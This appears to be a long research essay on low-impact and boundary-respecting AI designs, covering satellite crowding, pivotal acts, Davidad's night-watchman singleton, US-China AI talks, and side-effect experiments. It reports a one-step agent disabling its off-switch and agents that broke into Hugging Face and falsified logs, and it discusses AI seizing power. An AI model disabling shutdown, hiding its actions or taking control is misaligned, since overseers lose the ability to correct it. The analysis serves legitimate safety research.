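A penalty based on a list of facts about the Earth would count the dimming at once. AUP would penalize the agent for the energy it gained, but might add little penalty for the cold, because a less sunny Earth barely limits what an agent with its own power station in space can do. Nozick's condition also works better here than on the Moon, because uncollected sunlight already keeps everyone alive. The agent would have to leave people no worse off than they were with all of that sunlight.

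The agent could easily avoid the harm of shading the Earth. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so the agent could put its collectors almost anywhere else and still have more energy than it could use. But the boundary rule gives it no reason to choose those other places, so it would shade the Earth if doing so took slightly fewer resources.

Blocking 1 per cent of the sunlight from near the Earth would take about 1.3 million square kilometres of collectors, roughly the area of Peru, and nobody is close to building anything that large. According to Hindustan Times' *Could Orbital Data Centers Ruin the Night Sky?*, SpaceX has said that the satellites in its planned orbital data centre would measure up to 1,500 square metres each. A million of them would cover at most 1,500 square kilometres, which is too little to cool the Earth noticeably but enough to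 cause other problems.

### Satellites in shared orbits

Companies and governments have been filling low orbit quickly. Whitt (2026), in *Space is getting crowded. Here's the latest satellite report*, counts more than 15,800 working satellites in October 2026, over 10,000 of which belong to SpaceX's internet service Starlink. The astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell, cited in Hindustan Times, counts more than 17,000 active satellites, up from around 1,000 a decade ago. BGR's *How Many Starlink Satellites Are In Orbit Today?* explains that counts of Starlink's satellites vary partly because some include those still climbing to their working orbits or on their way down.

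Many more satellites may follow. In November 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved SpaceX's plan for up to a million satellites that would be solar-powered data centres. L.A. Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) reports that Amazon's satellite company, its competitor Viasat and the American Astronomical Society had opposed the plan. The satellites would pass over countries that had no vote in the FCC's decision.

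More satellites mean a higher risk of collision for everyone in the same orbits. Thiele, Heiland and colleagues (2025), in *An Orbital House of Cards*, estimate the rate of possible collisions between satellites, supposing that none of them can manoeuvre, as

Γ = ½ ∫ n² A v dV

Here n is the number of satellites per cubic kilometre, v is their typical speed relative to one another (about 10 kilometres per second near Starlink's altitude), and A is the target area one satellite presents to another. The integral adds up the rate over the volume V, and the factor of ½ avoids counting each pair twice. For a crowded layer about 550 kilometres up, the paper's estimate is one possible collision roughly every 11 days. Because n is squared, doubling the number of satellites there would make possible collisions four times as frequent, or about one every three days. An operator that adds satellites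 therefore increases the risk to those already there.

Thiele and colleagues also combine the risks from satellites, old rocket parts and debris across all of low orbit. If every satellite had lost the ability to manoeuvre in June 2025, they would have expected a possible collision after 5.5 days, compared with 164 days in 2018. On their assumptions, the chance of at least one possible collision in the first 24 hours rose from about 0.6 per cent to about 17 per cent between those years. Possible collisions include two satellites passing within 10 metres of each other, so some would be near misses.

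Operators routinely move their satellites to avoid collisions. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) cites a count of 148,696 avoidance manoeuvres by Starlink satellites between June and November 2025, or about 800 a day. A satellite that hits someone else's crosses a boundary that includes property. Even when operators avoid every collision, newcomers make their neighbours' work harder, but no boundary rule counts that as a violation.

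Debris can pass the cost on to future people. ESA (2026), in its annual Space Environment Report, expects debris in low orbit to keep growing through collisions even if nobody launches anything more. If present trends continue, it predicts a level of risk four times as high as its first target for long-term sustainability. At an altitude of around 2,000 kilometres, debris can stay up for 100,000 years, according to a debris expert quoted by O'Callaghan, in *If millions of satellites launch to space, is chaos the inevitable outcome?*

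Satellites reflect sunlight and already leave bright trails across astronomers' telescope images, hiding part of their view. The effect depends heavily on the number of satellites. Hainaut (2026), in *Large or bright satellite constellations*, calculates that about 60,000 satellites, each too faint to see with the naked eye, would add only about a ten-thousandth to the natural brightness of the night sky. With a million, most long exposures would contain trails. In his simulation of SpaceX's plan, a five-minute image taken straight overhead from a Chilean observatory more than an hour after twilight ends has more than eight trails on average.

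The Vera C. Rubin Observatory, also in Chile, is especially vulnerable because its camera photographs a very wide area of sky. *The Impact of Orbital Data Centers* (2026) simulates a constellation that would raise the background light in some of the observatory's filters by more than 1,000 per cent during twilight. *Rings in the Sky* (2026) finds that, without limits on brightness or numbers, people could see more satellites than stars with the naked eye at certain times of night.

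None of this crosses an astronomer's boundary, because the light enters her telescope in the usual way and the satellites are hundreds of kilometres from her home. A boundary-respecting agent could launch all million satellites if it kept the risk of hitting anyone low enough. A low-impact agent could probably launch only a few, since Armstrong and Levinstein's list of facts includes the brightness of the night sky.

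Locke's condition is more useful here than either design, because researchers can estimate how many satellites would leave enough for others. Hainaut suggests keeping the total below about 100,000, even if all of them are faint. On that estimate, tens of thousands of faint satellites would leave astronomers enough dark sky, but a million would not. The limit for collisions would be different, and would depend on the satellites' altitude and design.

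Somebody would still have to divide the 100,000 places. An equal split among about 190 countries would give each roughly 500, and Starlink alone already has more than 11,000 satellites. SpaceX's new licence encourages it to take far more. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026) reports that the company will lose its authorisation unless it has 100,000 of the new satellites (Hainaut's limit for the whole world) working by November 2035 and 500,000 by November 2038.

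If designers added Locke's condition to the boundary rule, the agent would lose much of its advantage in unclaimed places. It would stop launching satellites once it reached its fair share, and a rival agent that obeyed only the boundary rule could fill the remaining orbits. The first agent's owners would then have fewer satellites, and astronomers would still lose the dark sky. The condition would protect the sky only if it applied to every operator, but the FCC currently has no rules on satellite brightness.

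## Stopping dangerous AI projects

Some researchers expect that one developer's caution won't be enough to prevent an AI catastrophe. If a badly designed AI could kill everyone, building a safe one protects nobody from the next developer, who may be careless. Similarly, a company that launches only a few satellites cannot keep the sky dark while its rivals launch a million. Someone would have to stop the dangerous AI projects or make them harmless, and it is far from obvious that low-impact or boundary-respecting agents could help.

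The most drastic proposal is a pivotal act, a single large action by one actor that ends the period in which some AI project could cause a global catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone by default, gives the example of burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He does not recommend this. He chose the example to show roughly how much power an adequate act would take, and to acknowledge openly that such acts are frightening.

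### The argument against weak acts

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch quotes Yudkowsky's central argument from *AGI Ruin* against the hope for a pivotal act so gentle that a weak AI could perform it. Yudkowsky says a weak AI is passively safe, like a sponge, because it can do very little. But he argues that the act would have to stop every other project from destroying the world a year later, and be something people cannot already do without AI.

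Yudkowsky thinks no act meets all these conditions. People cannot stop the other developers today because those developers don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as anyone who might try. An AI that overcame them would have to do things its makers could not work out, and an AI that capable would no longer be too weak to be dangerous. For instance, it might burn every GPU by building microscopic machines that search data centres on every continent, and the same skills would let it kill the GPUs' owners.

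The makers would therefore depend on the AI's goals or constraints holding on the first attempt, in conditions they could never test beforehand. Waiting would not help much either. Yudkowsky supposes that two years after the first developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well.

The argument depends heavily on the owners of the chips resisting. If they agreed to switch the chips off, nobody would need an AI that could defeat them, and a fairly weak AI might help, for example by checking that a data centre was keeping to the agreement. The argument also concerns only a single act. Many weak measures by many actors might together be enough, even if none would be enough alone. Critch makes this second point, accepting that no weak act would be enough and concluding that no single actor should try to bring about the whole change.

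### Averting a catastrophe is an impact

A low-impact agent is penalized for averting this catastrophe, as it was for deflecting the asteroid. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 50 per cent in the baseline, and R is the number of percentage points by which the agent changes that chance. One version of the pivotal act works 95 per cent of the time and cuts the chance of catastrophe to 2.5 per cent, so its R is 47.5. A less reliable version works 60 per cent of the time and cuts the chance to 20 per cent, so its R is 30. Because the designers put a ceiling on u, both versions may earn the full task score of 1. If they do, and μ is 0.01, the reliable version scores about 0.53 overall and the less reliable one scores 0.70, so the agent chooses the version that leaves catastrophe eight times as likely. If μ is above about 0.033, the agent does nothing.

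The agent could improve its own score further by stopping every project and then restoring the old risk. It might release a program with a 50 per cent chance of starting a dangerous AI, much as the cancer agent offset its cure with killings.

A penalty with an upper limit fails in another way. Armstrong and Levinstein's version of R based on a list of facts cannot exceed 1, and an act that decides whether civilisation survives could push it close to 1 by itself. Further damage then adds almost nothing to the penalty. If μ is low enough for the agent to act at all, the agent has little reason to avoid killing a million people along the way.

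The designers could exempt whatever follows from stopping the dangerous projects. This has the same flaw as exempting the effects of a cancer cure, since machines that destroyed every GPU and then every hospital computer would be exempt too. The flaw is more serious here because the plan can't be tested on a small scale, the way doctors test a drug on a few patients. Destroying a few GPUs wouldn't show whether the rest of the plan is safe. The agent must also be strong enough to defeat the world's other developers, so the designers would be lifting the penalty where it is most needed.

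They also can't easily write a narrow list of permitted effects, because whether the catastrophe happens affects almost every fact an agent might track. For example, if everyone dies, the Shanghai stock exchange publishes no closing numbers. An exemption for the effects of people surviving would therefore cover most of those facts.

The probability pump from the asteroid case looks more promising. The designers would compare the agent's world with worlds in which the dangerous projects stopped without it. In most of those worlds, presumably, governments reached an agreement or developers lost interest, and the GPUs survived. The agent would therefore be penalized for burning the GPUs, but very little for helping negotiators. However, the pump needs an announcement of success, and this task has no date on which anyone could make one. Unlike an asteroid, which misses the Earth on a particular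 day, a dangerous AI project could start in any later year. The pump also doesn't account for harm from plans that fail, such as a war started by a failed attempt to disarm other countries.

An impact penalty that would stop one laboratory from attempting a pivotal act might not stop two laboratories that are racing to do it. Suppose each has a low-impact agent ready to shut down everyone else's projects, and each agent would do the whole job if the other did nothing. The shutdown is then part of each agent's baseline, so each calculates that its own contribution is close to zero, and both go ahead. Armstrong noticed this problem with backup agents in general.

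As with the asteroid, attainable utility preservation (AUP) would penalize an agent most heavily for stopping a dangerous AI project when stopping it was most urgent. AUP is much better suited to keeping an agent from becoming dangerous itself than to letting it stop a dangerous project.

A low-impact agent might help in small ways, such as finding a better way to detect hidden data centres, but it could not take the decisive step of stopping dangerous projects without an exemption that removes most of its safety. Yudkowsky's sponge comparison fits fairly well, because building a sponge does no harm but also does nothing to delay the next AI developer.

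### Davidad's alternative

Destroying other people's chips crosses boundaries at every scale Critch lists, from the firewall around a company's network to the border of its country. A boundary-respecting agent could not do it, however many lives were at stake. Davidad looked for a different plan to end the danger, one that includes respect for boundaries.

He described it in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, posted in December 2022. People and AI services would first write a scientific model of the world that people could understand. Other services would help people express, in the language of that model, what they wanted and above all what they wanted to avoid. A planner would then search for a policy (a rule for choosing actions), and a separate program would have to prove, with high confidence, how well the policy met those requirements within the model. Finally,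 human representatives would review the plan and vote on whether to deploy it, perhaps for a few decades.

The plan relies on what Davidad calls the deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" refers to duties and prohibitions). The hypothesis concerns features of possible futures that people can understand. Each feature stands for a kind of harm and has a score of zero if the harm is absent and below zero otherwise. According to the hypothesis, there is a set of these features such that keeping all the scores near zero makes human survival very likely, and technology within reach of present science could, with high probability, keep them at zero.

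His analogy is a concert. Someone who knows nothing about music can still protect the audience's hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. In the same way, designers might rule out extinction without solving ethics. Davidad hopes for a property Q that lies between two extremes:

everything people would endorse on reflection ⇒ Q ⇒ don't kill everyone

Q must be strong enough to imply survival, but it can leave out nearly everything else people value. He thought Critch and Scott Garrabrant's work on boundaries made such a property plausible.

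Nobody has shown that Q exists. A commenter in *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* doubts that any finite list of rules would ensure survival. The 80-decibel rule works because concerts damage hearing mainly through loudness, and people know this from experience. A planner far cleverer than its designers may find ways to kill people that the designers never thought to measure. Davidad answers, in part, that the proof covers every behaviour the model allows, including behaviour nobody anticipated. This helps only if the model is accurate enough and the list of harms is complete enough.

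According to a footnote in the plan, the agent would at first be scored only on how its own actions affected the features, compared with what would have happened otherwise. This would last for a fixed period while it built infrastructure across the planet. Davidad calls scoring the features themselves a simplification for this period, which suggests that afterwards they would count no matter who was responsible. The agent would therefore begin by avoiding its own boundary violations, like a low-impact agent whose list of facts contains only boundaries and similar protections, and later start guarding against other people's violations.

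### The night watchman

*«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* collects remarks by Davidad, including his August 2022 proposal for a "night watchman Singleton". A singleton is a single decision-maker that no rival can overrule. The name comes from the night-watchman state, a government that protects people from violence and does little else. Davidad's singleton would guarantee its citizens, who might include AIs, a basic level of security. Everyone could then have their own AI, because the watchman would keep those AIs from going to war.

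He also sketched what it would maximise. Let bᵢ be zero if nobody violates citizen i's boundaries, and negative in proportion to any violation. Let rᵢ be zero if citizen i has at least a basic share of natural resources, and negative if not. One way to write his description is

U = minᵢ min(bᵢ, rᵢ)

The watchman would try only to raise the lowest score of any citizen. Suppose an attack would put ten people at −10, and the watchman can prevent it by breaking into a workshop, which puts the owner at −3. The lowest score is then −3 instead of −10, so the watchman breaks in. If the break-in would put the owner at −12, it lets the attack happen, even if the attack would hurt ten million people. And if somebody elsewhere is already at −20 and beyond help, U is −20 whatever the watchman does, so it has no reason to prevent the attack. A designer could repair this last fault by having the watchman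 compare the second-lowest scores when the lowest are equal, and so on. But even the repaired formula permits the watchman to cross a boundary whenever that spares somebody a worse crossing, so the watchman is not a boundary-respecting agent in the strict sense.

In January 2023 Davidad said his favourite goal for an AI was to "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings". A month later he said that a watchman able to "credibly threaten force" was necessary if powerful new AIs might appear, but that perhaps it should only defend boundaries, including those of aggressors.

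Much of that defence would not require crossing anyone's boundaries. With the owners' permission, an agent could repair the software in power stations or help laboratories screen orders for dangerous DNA. It could also block attacks as they reached networks whose owners had asked for protection. A strict boundary-respecting agent could do all of this on a very large scale, which would probably make many AI disasters less likely.

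This may not be enough for the worst case. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that hides something lethal in people's bodies and triggers it everywhere at once. Nobody could block that attack once it started, so a defender would have to stop the project earlier, perhaps while the AI was still in training. At that point the developers would not have crossed anyone's boundaries, so if the watchman entered their data centre, it would be the first to cross one.

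A strict boundary-respecting agent cannot make credible threats of force. Its rule might allow the threat itself, which reaches people through their eyes and ears as a warning does, but people who know the rule also know that the agent will never carry out the threat. Davidad's watchman needs a rule that sometimes lets it use force, and its designers then have to specify when.

### Who decides what counts as aggression

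One answer is that a dangerous AI project is like a badly built dam above a town. Its developers are imposing a risk on everyone, and imposing a risk above some threshold could count as crossing people's boundaries even before anything goes wrong. An AI agent that entered the data centre to stop the project would then be defending people.

People disagree enormously about how risky AI projects are. If an AI agent were allowed to stop any project with at least a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, one expert might put a project's risk at 0.1 per cent and another at 50 per cent. Nobody can settle the matter by running a hundred such projects and counting the catastrophes. Engineers can inspect a dam for signs that it will fail, but AI projects are harder to check this way. Whoever estimates the risk therefore also decides which data centres the agent may enter.

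"Defend boundaries" does not determine the right response even to a clear trespass. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise in 2026 and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. A watchman might have blocked the intrusion, switched off the agents, or shut down the company that ran them.

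An AI built to stop dangerous AI projects would itself be suspected of being dangerous. Davidad acknowledged that if it ever failed, everyone could lose everything. A government that put the chance of failure above the threshold could reasonably regard building such an AI as an act of aggression, and might attack it first.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines a more limited version of such an authority. In this version, an AI far more capable than any human institution has one defined job, such as monitoring extinction risks or checking that countries keep to a treaty. National and local governments keep every other power. People can suspend, replace or dissolve the AI, and they must regularly renew its mandate. Rost assumes that the AI sincerely tries to do its job, but finds that the arrangement fails four of six tests from political theory and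 AI safety research for structural reasons.

Better institutions might fix two of these failures. A single authority is a single point of failure. Its mandate also tends to grow, because legislatures give it more work when it performs well, people approve afterwards when it oversteps in an emergency, and the limits of any job are vague. The mandate of an authority that guards against dangerous AI could easily grow for all three reasons. Stopping an AI project might require controlling chip factories, and then the electricity they use.

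The other two failures concern legitimacy and domination, and Rost thinks they need new political theory. Citizens cannot judge reasons that no human mind can follow. They are also dominated, in the philosopher Philip Pettit's sense, if someone has unchecked power to interfere with them, even if that power is never used. On this view, a watchman that never harmed anyone would still dominate the people it guarded. Their right to switch it off would mean little if it could stop them.

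Rost considers the objection that an AI more capable than everyone was bound to fail tests drawn from democratic theory. He replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing bodies such as central banks and the European Commission, so they do not automatically reject all expert authority. His answer is reasonable but limited, because no existing body resembles such an AI.

Davidad's plan does somewhat better on legitimacy than the authority Rost describes. People would understand the model of the world and the list of prohibited harms, even if they could not follow how the planner found its policy, so a citizen could ask whether the watchman AI had followed a published rule. The plan does less to prevent domination. Rost suggests having several AIs check one another, but if they were strong enough to restrain each other, there would no longer be a singleton.

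### What became of the plan

Davidad took his ideas to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, where they became a programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme has £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Its current aims are much narrower than ending the danger from AI.

The programme's original thesis, published in early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks an AI's proposed actions against a safety specification. In the revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

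AI had also advanced faster than Davidad expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he says he had come to expect ordinary AI companies to soon produce many of the abilities his programme had planned to develop. ARIA cancelled that part of the programme and moved £18 million to software tools for writing and checking proofs. It also concluded that rapid progress had disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. By the end of April 2026, Davidad had handed the programme to Nora Ammann after almost three years in charge, and he is now its technical adviser (ARIA, 2026).

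The programme will finish at the end of 2027, and its first practical focus is cybersecurity. Davidad's leading idea for a demonstration in late 2025 was a firewall with a mathematical proof that it works, which could protect the internet connections that power grids and water systems now use. This kind of boundary defence needs no force, because the owner of the power grid installs the firewall. Ammann's thesis also includes a limited form of the impact penalty, since one kind of specification it covers caps the probability of harm compared with doing nothing.

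The change of direction is evidence more about politics than about mathematics. The people who knew the plan best decided that the world was unlikely to agree on a gatekeeper in time, and a watchman would have required far more agreement. No test had shown the deontic sufficiency hypothesis to be false.

### Pivotal processes

Critch argues that planning a pivotal act is dangerous even if nobody carries it out. If a laboratory intends to burn all GPUs, its rivals will fear that it may destroy the world by mistake, and they will race to finish first, perhaps to perform a pivotal act of their own. The laboratory would also have to hire people willing to violate other companies' property and other countries' borders for the greater good. Its chief executive would then have to worry that one of them might leave with a copy of the AI to pursue a different idea of the greater good.

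Critch proposes a pivotal process instead of a pivotal act, meaning a change of the same size brought about by many actors over time. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices that emit electromagnetic pulses can shut down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if companies designed the emitters and each state installed them in its own territory. Critch expects the process to be slower to coordinate but safer, because people can introduce it piece by piece and nobody has reason to fear a sudden seizure of power.

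Yudkowsky replied that the immune system sounded less frightening only because Critch had left it vague. He asked who would control the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence a country would face if it refused. Other readers worried that a device that destroys electronics with a pulse might not be very different from a missile, so firing one at a computer in China or Russia after a false alarm could look like an attack. They also worried that any program complicated enough to recognise a rogue AI is probably complicated enough for that AI to hack.

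A boundary-respecting agent could design the emitters and install them in any data centre whose owner agreed. Governments might make an emitter a condition of buying advanced chips, which would leave each company free to refuse both the chips and the emitter. The agent could not install an emitter where the owner had refused, even on a government's orders, for the same reason that it could not take part in a forced vaccination.

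Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, defends thinking in terms of pivotal acts. He believes that AI destroys the world by default and that no gradual process will lead to safety without a deliberate, decisive event. He is not reassured by how rare such events have been in history, because advanced AI is new and its effects depend on its own details. He also thinks that naming a concrete act forces people to face trade-offs they can avoid when they only hope vaguely for better institutions.

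The critic he was answering compared AI safety to running a nuclear power plant. Armed police could in principle have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and stopping the reactor. But most of a plant's safety comes from many layers of protection, each of which stops some failures from spreading. The critic thought talk of pivotal acts encourages people to look for heroic rescues and neglect these layers of protection.

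Bensinger and Critch disagree less than their vocabulary suggests. A treaty that every major power signs on the same day is a deliberate, decisive event that involves many actors. They mainly disagree about whether many actors will achieve anything on that scale before somebody builds a lethal AI. Bensinger's demand for concreteness is reasonable, and Critch has not fully met it. But burning all GPUs is not a usable plan either, so defenders of pivotal acts have not yet gained an advantage by being concrete.

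### Could everyone agree?

Consent would remove the conflict between stopping dangerous projects and respecting boundaries. A country could agree in advance that if it broke an AI treaty, a designated authority may enter its data centres and switch them off. The authority could then credibly threaten force while crossing only the boundaries the country had agreed to let it cross. As with the patient under anaesthetic, the earlier agreement would have to stay valid after the country changed its mind, and a strict agent might not accept that it was still valid.

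A single refusal matters more here than in most of the earlier cases, because one lethal AI could be enough to cause a catastrophe. A vaccination campaign can succeed if almost a fifth of people refuse, and a railway can go round a farmer who refuses. If each actor able to build a lethal AI agrees to stop with probability 0.9, independently of the others, six actors all agree about 53 per cent of the time and twenty only about 12 per cent. Agreement therefore gets harder every year as the technology spreads to more actors. Yudkowsky adds that even a complete agreement among the leading actors would only delay the danger, because others become able to build the same thing with less computing power.

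Some AI companies have themselves asked for restraint. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to letting in the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Each company would be opening its own boundary for a stated purpose, but the evaluators could not study companies that didn't invite them.

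The United States and China have been slow to agree on limits to AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes a 2024 meeting in Switzerland at which the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said Beijing naturally sees any American proposal for limits as "a trap". The two countries did agree later in 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

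In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one country tells the other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

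When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of what he calls superintelligence, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi asked that the two countries address the security risks together and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). They left their dispute over advanced chips unresolved, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that they are expected to meet again in Miami in December.

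AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports one further commitment from the talks. According to the US Treasury secretary, both leaders want people always involved in military decisions that use AI. A boundary-respecting agent could help with promises like these, for instance by designing a way for each country to check the other's systems without learning its military secrets. It could not use them to justify switching off a data centre in either country, because neither government has agreed to that.

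## Agents tested in simulated worlds

Researchers have tested low-impact agents on much smaller jobs than curing cancer or deflecting an asteroid. The agents push crates, collect coins and play text games in simulated worlds, where researchers can easily count the tasks completed and the damage done. The main experiments date from 2019 and 2020 and used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. More recent work applies similar penalties to language models.

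### Crates, vases and an off-switch

Turner and colleagues first tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) in five gridworlds, small boards of squares. At each step the agent moves one square or does nothing, and a run lasts at most 20 steps. The agent earns 1 point for its task, which is usually to reach a goal square. Each world also offers a way to do harm that doesn't affect the agent's reward, such as pushing a crate into a corner or bumping into a person who paces back and forth. The researchers subtracted 2 points for this harm when they assessed the agents, so an agent that finished the task but did the harm scored −1.

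The penalty used 30 auxiliary goals, each giving a random value to every possible state of the board. None of them described crates or people. The table shows which agents achieved the best possible outcome in each world. Relative reachability is an earlier penalty that counts only the states an agent has made harder to reach.

| Agent | Crate | Pacing person | Off-switch | Vase on belt | Person awaiting pallet |
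|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP, planning several steps ahead | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AUP, comparing one step only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |

The planning version of AUP completed the task without harm in four worlds despite its penalty. In the off-switch world, the best outcome is to leave the task unfinished, because the switch turns the agent off after two steps and the agent can reach the goal only by disabling the switch.

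The one-step version disabled the switch because it compares acting now with waiting for a single step. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on, and each step's delay multiplies a reward by 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 250 points. Waiting one step and then disabling it is worth 249, so the penalty is 1. The planning version looks far enough ahead to compare staying on with being off, which makes the penalty about 250. The one-step comparison might also let an agent build a lunar industry month by month.

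### One run, move by move

In the crate world, the agent's direct route to the goal pushes the crate down into a corner, where it stays permanently. A slightly longer route pushes the crate sideways, and the agent can later push it back. Suppose the direct route takes five moves and the longer one seven. The fractions below, all invented except the last, are the AUP penalty divided by its scale, before multiplying by λ.

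1. The agent steps left, which slightly changes what it can reach (0.01).
2. It steps down and now stands beside the crate (0.01).
3. It steps right and pushes the crate one square along (0.05).
4. It takes three ordinary steps towards the goal (0.01 each).
5. It steps onto the goal and the run ends. It can no longer achieve any auxiliary goal, so it has lost everything it could have attained by waiting (1.00).

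The last step therefore earns 1 − λ, or 0.33 at the default λ of 0.67. On the direct route, the agent first pushes the crate into the corner (0.30), then takes three ordinary steps and reaches the goal. With later rewards discounted as before, the totals are as follows.

| Plan | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.67 | λ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route, crate in corner | 0.971 | 0.104 | −0.461 |
| Longer route, crate pushed sideways | 0.965 | 0.256 | −0.207 |
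| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When λ is 0.01, the agent traps the crate to save two moves. Between about 0.03 and 0.91 it takes the longer route, and above that it stands still. Turner and colleagues found the same order in their experiments, where small values of λ led to side effects in the crate world and the agent never ended a run by reaching the goal when λ was above 1. Designers who started with a high λ and lowered it would therefore find the safe behaviour before the harmful one, as the procedure for choosing μ requires.

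The limit at λ = 1 has little to do with impact in the ordinary sense, though. AUP penalizes the agent for reaching the goal because that ends the game, whereas a real agent would usually keep running after it finished a job. The limit is therefore not evidence of how much change an AUP agent would accept in a cancer laboratory.

### A world with billions of states

Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that live or die at each step depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) turned it into a test of side effects, in which an agent walks through the grid, creating and destroying cells. SafeLife has billions of states, compared with dozens in the gridworlds, and an agent can disturb a moving pattern just by walking near it.

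In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) trained AUP agents on four SafeLife tasks. The agents earned reward for building grey cells in marked places or for removing red ones. The worlds also contained green patterns that did not affect the reward. The side-effect score measured how much the green cells at the end of a run differed from what they would have been without the agent. The comparison agent used the same learning algorithm, PPO, without the AUP penalty.

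Because the environment had so many states, the agent could not easily learn how well it could achieve dozens of random goals. Turner and colleagues instead had it act at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress what it saw into a single number. The only auxiliary goal was to make this number large, though the researchers had not chosen what it should represent.

| Task | Reward compared with PPO | Side effects compared with PPO |
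|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells | higher | 28% |
| Build grey cells among more green patterns | lower | 63% |
| Build grey cells while new yellow cells keep appearing | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | about the same | about 75% |

The AUP agent did better than PPO in two of the four tasks, although Wainwright and Eckersley had suspected that avoiding side effects must reduce performance on the task. These gains also show that PPO had not found the best strategy, since adding a penalty could not improve an agent that already did the task perfectly. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have guided the agent's learning. Each AUP run took about 8 hours on a graphics chip, compared with about 6 for PPO. Because the penalty affects only what the agent learns to do, the agent can still cause expensive damage while it is learning.

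They increased λ gradually during training, to 0.1 in the main experiments. This version of the penalty is not divided by a scale, so its λ can't be compared with the 0.67 used in the gridworlds. In further tests on the easiest building task, a final λ of 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and higher values made it stop moving. An agent can become idle because the penalty grows too large before it has learned to work carefully, so idleness doesn't prove that no careful plan exists.

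Turner and colleagues also tried a cruder penalty, which counted how many cells differed from the start of the run. In three tasks where little changed by itself, this penalty usually protected the green patterns better than AUP, but the agent earned less reward. In the world where yellow cells kept appearing, the agent usually earned nothing and wandered erratically, because the penalty also counted changes the agent had not caused.

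### Keeping later tasks possible

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) starts from the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. For example, an agent that breaks a vase while carrying a box can't later put flowers in the vase. The method therefore adds a reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable.

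A future task is to bring about some randomly chosen state of the world. If the agent would need n steps, the task is worth γⁿ, where γ is slightly below 1. The agent's extra reward is the average value of these tasks multiplied by a weight β. On its own, this reward creates a new problem in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a dish travels along a conveyor belt towards a customer. Many future tasks require the dish to exist, so the agent takes it off the belt before the customer can eat it.

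To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent with an imaginary one that did nothing from the start. If the imaginary agent would need n′ steps, the task is worth

γ^max(n, n′)

With γ at 0.99, a task that would take the real agent 3 steps and the imaginary one 10 is worth 0.90 instead of 0.97. A task that needs the dish is worth nothing because the customer would have eaten the dish if the agent had not acted, so the agent has no reason to interfere.

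They tested the method in the sushi restaurant, a room with a vase, the crate world, and two puzzles in which an agent collects coins among movable boxes. The table gives the average number of times per run that the agent took the sushi or caused a side effect.

| Extra reward for | Sushi | Vase | Crate | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
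| Future tasks, computed exactly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not run |
| Future tasks, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The agent rewarded for being able to return to its starting state did badly wherever the task required an irreversible step. Collecting a coin makes the coin disappear, so the agent loses this reward whatever else it does and has no reason to avoid trapping the boxes. Krakovna and colleagues compare this to cooking, where such an agent would treat breaking an egg and setting the kitchen on fire as equally bad. Most of the projects in the earlier sections also require irreversible steps.

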